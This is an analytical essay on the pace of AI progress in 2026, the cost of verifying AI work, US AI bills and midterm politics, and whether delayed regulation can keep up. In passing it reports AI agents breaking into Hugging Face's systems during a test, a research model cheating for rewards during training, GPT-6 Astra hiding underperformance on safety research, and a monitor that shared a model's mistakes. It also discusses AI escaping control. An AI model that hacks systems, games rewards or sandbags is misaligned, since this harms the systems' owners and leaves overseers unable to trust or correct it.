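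The best evidence so far of AI repairing things on a large scale comes from software security. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Criminals can no longer use those flaws against updated computers.

Microsoft can tell its own engineers to fix its products, but repairs are much slower when the finder has to persuade someone else to make them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. The true share could be higher, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list. Others may be too recent to have been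 fixed yet.

The number of known flaws is also rising quickly, with more than 100,000 recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before, so attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many flaws.

### The cost of checking

Maintainers have to check a reported flaw before they can fix it, and somebody has to test that the fix doesn't break anything else. If each of those 4,866 reports took two hours, the work would occupy one person for more than five years. AI can produce the reports cheaply, but the maintainers, some of whom are volunteers, have to do the checking.

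*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes this problem in general terms by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work.) The cost of automation falls rapidly as AI improves, but the cost of verification falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and companies become more tempted to use unchecked work.

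Suppose an AI agent writes a piece of software for $1, and a thorough check costs $100. The software has a 2% chance of a serious error, which would cost the company $1,000 and its customers and other outsiders $9,000. Without a check, the company's expected loss is only $20, so it saves money by skipping the check. But the expected loss to everyone is $200, twice the cost of checking. The other $180 is the expected external cost of the unchecked software. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this a Trojan Horse externality because the work looks finished but may contain a hidden error.

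If the company also had to pay for outsiders' losses, it would choose to check. The paper therefore expects more of the profit to go to those who can guarantee results and insure them. Making the company pay is Pigou's remedy applied to checking, and it has the limits that Trout found in insurance against catastrophes. It also works only if someone can trace the loss to the error, which was possible for Hugging Face only because the agents had left files behind.

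Companies sometimes skip checks even when they would suffer much of the harm themselves. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Anthropic was able to stop for a month, but a company under more pressure from rivals might have carried on.

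AI can also make checking cheaper, and for some work it already has, because a computer can verify a mathematical proof or run thousands of tests on a program. The problem remains for work whose quality is hard to measure, and when the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. Using a different kind of checker, or a person for the most dangerous decisions, would help but cost more.

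People also have to learn to check work. Junior programmers and analysts develop judgement by doing routine work and having someone senior correct it. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that companies will automate that work and leave themselves with too few experts later. Today's experts may hasten this shortage, because each time they correct an AI system they create a record that a developer can use to train their replacement. No single company has much reason to prevent the shortage, since a junior employee it trains can leave for a competitor.

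## United States lawmaking and the pace of AI progress in 2026

A law can force companies to pay for checks they would rather skip, but Congress needs time to pass it and regulators need more time to enforce it, while AI models keep improving. November 2026 is a useful month for comparing the pace of US lawmaking with that of AI, because voters elected a new Congress and METR published new measurements of AI progress.

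### How fast models are improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and records how long each one takes. An AI agent then tries every task six times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

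*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR needed the new set because the old one gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes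 to 5 hours.

The bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. A newcomer can do them without knowing a company's history, and a computer can usually score the result. METR has begun to add tasks that need judgement, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

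Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI models do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the best models of 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, while Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google imply about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the requests in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If real work is what matters, lawmakers may have more time than METR's headline figure suggests.

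### Progress at Anthropic

METR's other November result is an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

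Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

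METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further over the next year. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved up their forecast of AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, and now think it will probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That is a lot to infer from such an uncertain estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

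Lawmakers learned about the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There it called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign. In a securities filing in early November, the company said that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged on 6 November that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current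 ones.

Congress can require companies to disclose such figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. Most of the key evidence in that assessment is not public.

### What voters said and did

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

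| Poll | Dates | Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
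| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The wording probably explains much of the range. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for the slowdown and a condition for ending it, while CBS's gave neither. The Fox poll found that a majority was already worried in January, months before the public heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

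A poll doesn't show whether people care enough about an issue to base their vote on it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more said the same of other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

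Those local measures had much clearer results. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 ballot measures on data centres across ten states, of which the industry lost 40. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists voter anger over data centres among the things that helped Democrats. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

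Political groups focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent the other $44.4 million. Two groups in the second camp targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The largest network on the industry's side had received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman.

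That record is less impressive than it looks, because Republicans did very badly almost everywhere in 2026. The industry's critics also outspent it, so the election did not test whether voters could beat a much richer opponent. Even so, the result is good evidence that political voice still works on AI. Despite years of ranked feeds and persuasive chatbots, voters voted against something they disliked and got the result they wanted in 40 of 41 places.

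As with a clinic in Brazil, voters can see a data centre and a local government can control it, but neither is true of an AI model. A county that turns down a data centre protects its own water and electricity, but the company can train the same model somewhere else. Still, these local votes may affect AI progress by accident. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity.

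### Three bills and no law

Federal proposals became much stronger during the year. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements for the largest developers included independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

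After news of the break-ins, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent the Senate a letter on 16 September asking for binding government safety standards and for Congress to leave strong state laws alone (ARI, 2026). The letter cited the summer's incidents as proof that voluntary transparency was not enough. Congress was moving slowly at that point. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

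*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It is still a discussion draft, though it has one Republican backer.

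None of the three is law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If it passed in March 2027, for example, the emergency power would take effect eight months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and most of the other measures would take effect in September 2028, 26 months after the break-in.

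Congress's past inaction gives some reason to expect worse. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites the journalist Casey Newton's reminder that Congress never passed meaningful social media regulation after 2016 and left the job mainly to judges and juries. The White House has been quicker, and a group there called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can issue an executive order or deadline within weeks, but a later president can withdraw it just as quickly.

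### How late can a correction be?

A simple equation shows why the length of the delay matters so much. Suppose a harm *x* grows in proportion to its size at rate *g*. People try to remove it, but need time *d* to measure the harm, agree on a remedy and put the remedy into force. Their correction today therefore matches the harm as it was *d* months ago:

*x*′(*t*) = *g* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

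Here *x*′ is the rate at which the harm changes and *k* is the strength of the correction. Any *k* larger than *g* would eventually eliminate the harm if there were no delay, but a delayed correction can do so only if *g* × *d* is below 1.

The mathematician N. D. Hayes worked out the exact conditions for equations of this kind in 1950. Control engineers face similar limits when they try to steady something that is inherently unstable, such as certain fighter aircraft. In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the engineer Gunter Stein warned that no design can remove these limits, citing the Chernobyl reactor as one example.

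The limit exists because the harm outgrows a correction that is too weak, while one that is too strong overshoots by pushing against a problem that has already shrunk. A longer delay narrows the range of correction strengths that work. The table applies Hayes's conditions to a harm that doubles every 3.6 months, for which *g* is about 0.19 a month.

| Delay | *g* × *d* | Values of *k* that work |
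|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.19 | between 1 and 7.5 times *g* |
| 3 months | 0.58 | between 1 and 2.1 times *g* |
| 5 months | 0.96 | between 1 and 1.06 times *g* |
| 6 months | 1.16 | none |

The correction can be delayed by at most about 5.2 months, and with a delay that long a government would have to choose its strength almost perfectly. In an 18-month delay the harm doubles five times, so it is 32 times its original size when the first correction arrives.

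A very strong correction can overshoot when it comes late. Suppose a new harm starts at 1 and the government, after its 18-month delay, uses a *k* large enough to bring the harm to zero by month 36. At first the correction is far too small, because it is based on the harm 18 months earlier, and the harm climbs to about 109 in month 31 before falling to zero in month 36. The correction then keeps getting stronger, because it is still responding to the earlier rise in harm, and by month 54 the equation gives *x* = −16,384. A negative harm could represent rules that block useful products long after the original danger has passed. No legislature would behave this mechanically, though some have ignored a problem for years and then banned too much.

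This example illustrates the condition and is not a forecast. A time horizon measures what models can do, and nobody has shown that harm grows at the same rate. Many new abilities do no damage, while one dangerous ability could do a great deal at once. Real harms also stop growing exponentially at some point, after which a late correction can catch up. That may be how people survived many slow corrections in the past.

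Governments can also overcome the limit by acting on a forecast instead of last year's harm, as they did with the ozone layer, but the forecast has to be accurate. If a regulator plans for a doubling every 4.5 months and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, it prepares for a 16-fold increase over 18 months and gets a 32-fold one.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people who worry about this race are measuring the wrong speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organizations. Methods can improve very fast while the effects on society take decades. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way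 people worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital won't let a model choose treatments merely because it did well on an exam. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up essay in September 2025, they noted that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had used its reasoning models on a typical day, almost a year after the first one came out.

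Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. More and more human work would consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. Companies would have good reasons to keep systems controllable, since uncontrollable ones do poor work and get their owners sued. They therefore favour policies that make society resilient, such as better cyber defences and more incident reporting, over restrictions meant to stop a superintelligence.

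In the equation, the time available for a correction depends heavily on whether they are right about speed. If harm grows with adoption, and adoption doubles every year, a correction can take up to 17 months. If adoption doubles every two years, the correction can take almost three years, so even the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would be soon enough.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Naam's figures suggest models are much less reliable at real work than on benchmarks. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise. Institutions have also adapted. Within six months of the first break-in reports, voters had elected a new Congress and members had written bills far tougher than the June draft.

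But the break-ins fit the argument less well. The agents that entered Hugging Face did their damage during a test, before anyone had adopted the model that did most of it, so the harm did not depend on hospitals or factories redesigning anything. Much of METR's evidence about acceleration also comes from inside an AI developer, which can start using a new model without first persuading customers to buy it. Slow adoption protects people from harms that require adoption, such as schools' entrenched dependence on language models, but offers little protection from a system that does harm inside the company that built it or reaches others over the internet.

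Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that the break-ins were ordinary accidents. People contained them, fixed the causes and published reports, and nobody lost control for long. That is true so far, but partly because the models' abilities were limited.

The disagreement is narrower than it may sound. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of common ground in *Asterisk* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do everything people can, and that a system that capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon and companies deployed it. They also agreed that governments should build the capacity to watch for AI rapidly accelerating its own development in secret. METR's figures for Anthropic are an early, partly hidden measurement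 of that acceleration, though a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks is far from an intelligence explosion.

### Making corrections arrive sooner

Because the condition depends on *g* × *d*, people can satisfy it by shortening the delay or slowing the growth. Trading halts shorten the delay to seconds by fixing the trigger in advance. Laws can similarly shorten it by setting deadlines.

In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste on a fixed schedule. If the agency had not set a standard for one of the listed wastes by May 1990, companies would automatically lose the right to dispose of that waste on land. The agency issued the last scheduled batch of standards on time. The rule worked partly because companies, which usually benefit when a regulator is late, needed the agency to finish.

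An AI law could borrow this idea. For example, it might forbid developers to release any model more capable than their last one if the regulator had no safety standard after six months. Developers would then have a strong reason to lend the regulator their experts. But a rushed regulator might adopt whatever the industry wrote, or companies might lobby to repeal the automatic rule just before it took effect. A milder version would make a developer's own published safety policy binding until the official standard was ready, which would require no new expertise.

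Licensing goes further because the regulator checks a product before it reaches the public, without waiting for someone to be injured, notice the injury and complain. The MONITOR Act would apply this kind of check to releases and, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, however, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of it. The SAFE AI Act covers this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. That still would not prevent accidents during testing, which would need separate rules about isolating the tests. Licensing also depends on good tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. An evaluator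 who can't tell whether a model is dangerous has to risk either approving a dangerous model or delaying a harmless one.

### Slowing the models down

People could also keep the delay and slow the growth of harm. An 18-month delay would be short enough only if the harm in the equation doubled no more than about once every 12.5 months. If that harm grows as fast as METR's time horizons, AI progress would have to slow to less than a third of its current pace.

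Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to moderate its pace. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it isn't entirely fair to call a company hypocritical for making this appeal while speeding up. That risk is also a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everybody.

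Anthropic's own draft bill is harder to defend. After the draft leaked in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability improves to one in five.

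Perplexity is attractive because developers already calculate it, and it has fallen as models became more capable. But on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting text. A developer could also game the measure by making a capable model worse at prediction.

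Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. The research model that attacked Hugging Face had sometimes earned rewards for cheating during that kind of training, and GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research grew during it. A limit on perplexity could slow the progress it measures but speed up a more dangerous kind. Kaplan is a senior figure at a rival company and has an interest in which measure the industry chooses, but the argument is sound. Kaplan also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so the two companies may still agree on a better measure.

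Limits on computing power have a similar problem. California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some of the best in the world, because better methods had reduced the computing they needed. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into developing them, rather than naming a single measure. It could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. This flexibility makes the rule harder to game, but leaves much to the regulator's judgement and its ability to resist lobbying.

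### China and the costs of a slowdown

In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers did not, an American lead of six months' progress would disappear within a year. People who fear AI systems that nobody controls would then have to worry about them in China, where American voters have no say.

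The objection is strongest against a long slowdown by one country. Several things weaken it. Chinese developers may be copying American methods, in which case slower progress in America would slow them too. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also hold them back if the American government enforced them well. Enforcement is at least in doubt, since members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December about claims that its chips had reached China through another company. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would threaten people in both countries, which gives both governments a reason to negotiate. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and a limit defined by perplexity or by secret research methods would be very hard to inspect from outside.

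A slowdown also postpones medical advances and better defences against hackers. If developers slowed to a doubling every 12.5 months for a year and a half, their models would end up where they would otherwise have been after about five months, and everyone would wait roughly 13 months longer for whatever good those models could do. Companies might also stockpile chips and ideas, then jump ahead when the limit ended, leaving regulators with a worse version of the same problem. A long wait would be easiest to justify if regulators used it to write and test their standards. If they started only when the slowdown ended, people would have waited the extra 13 months for almost no gain.
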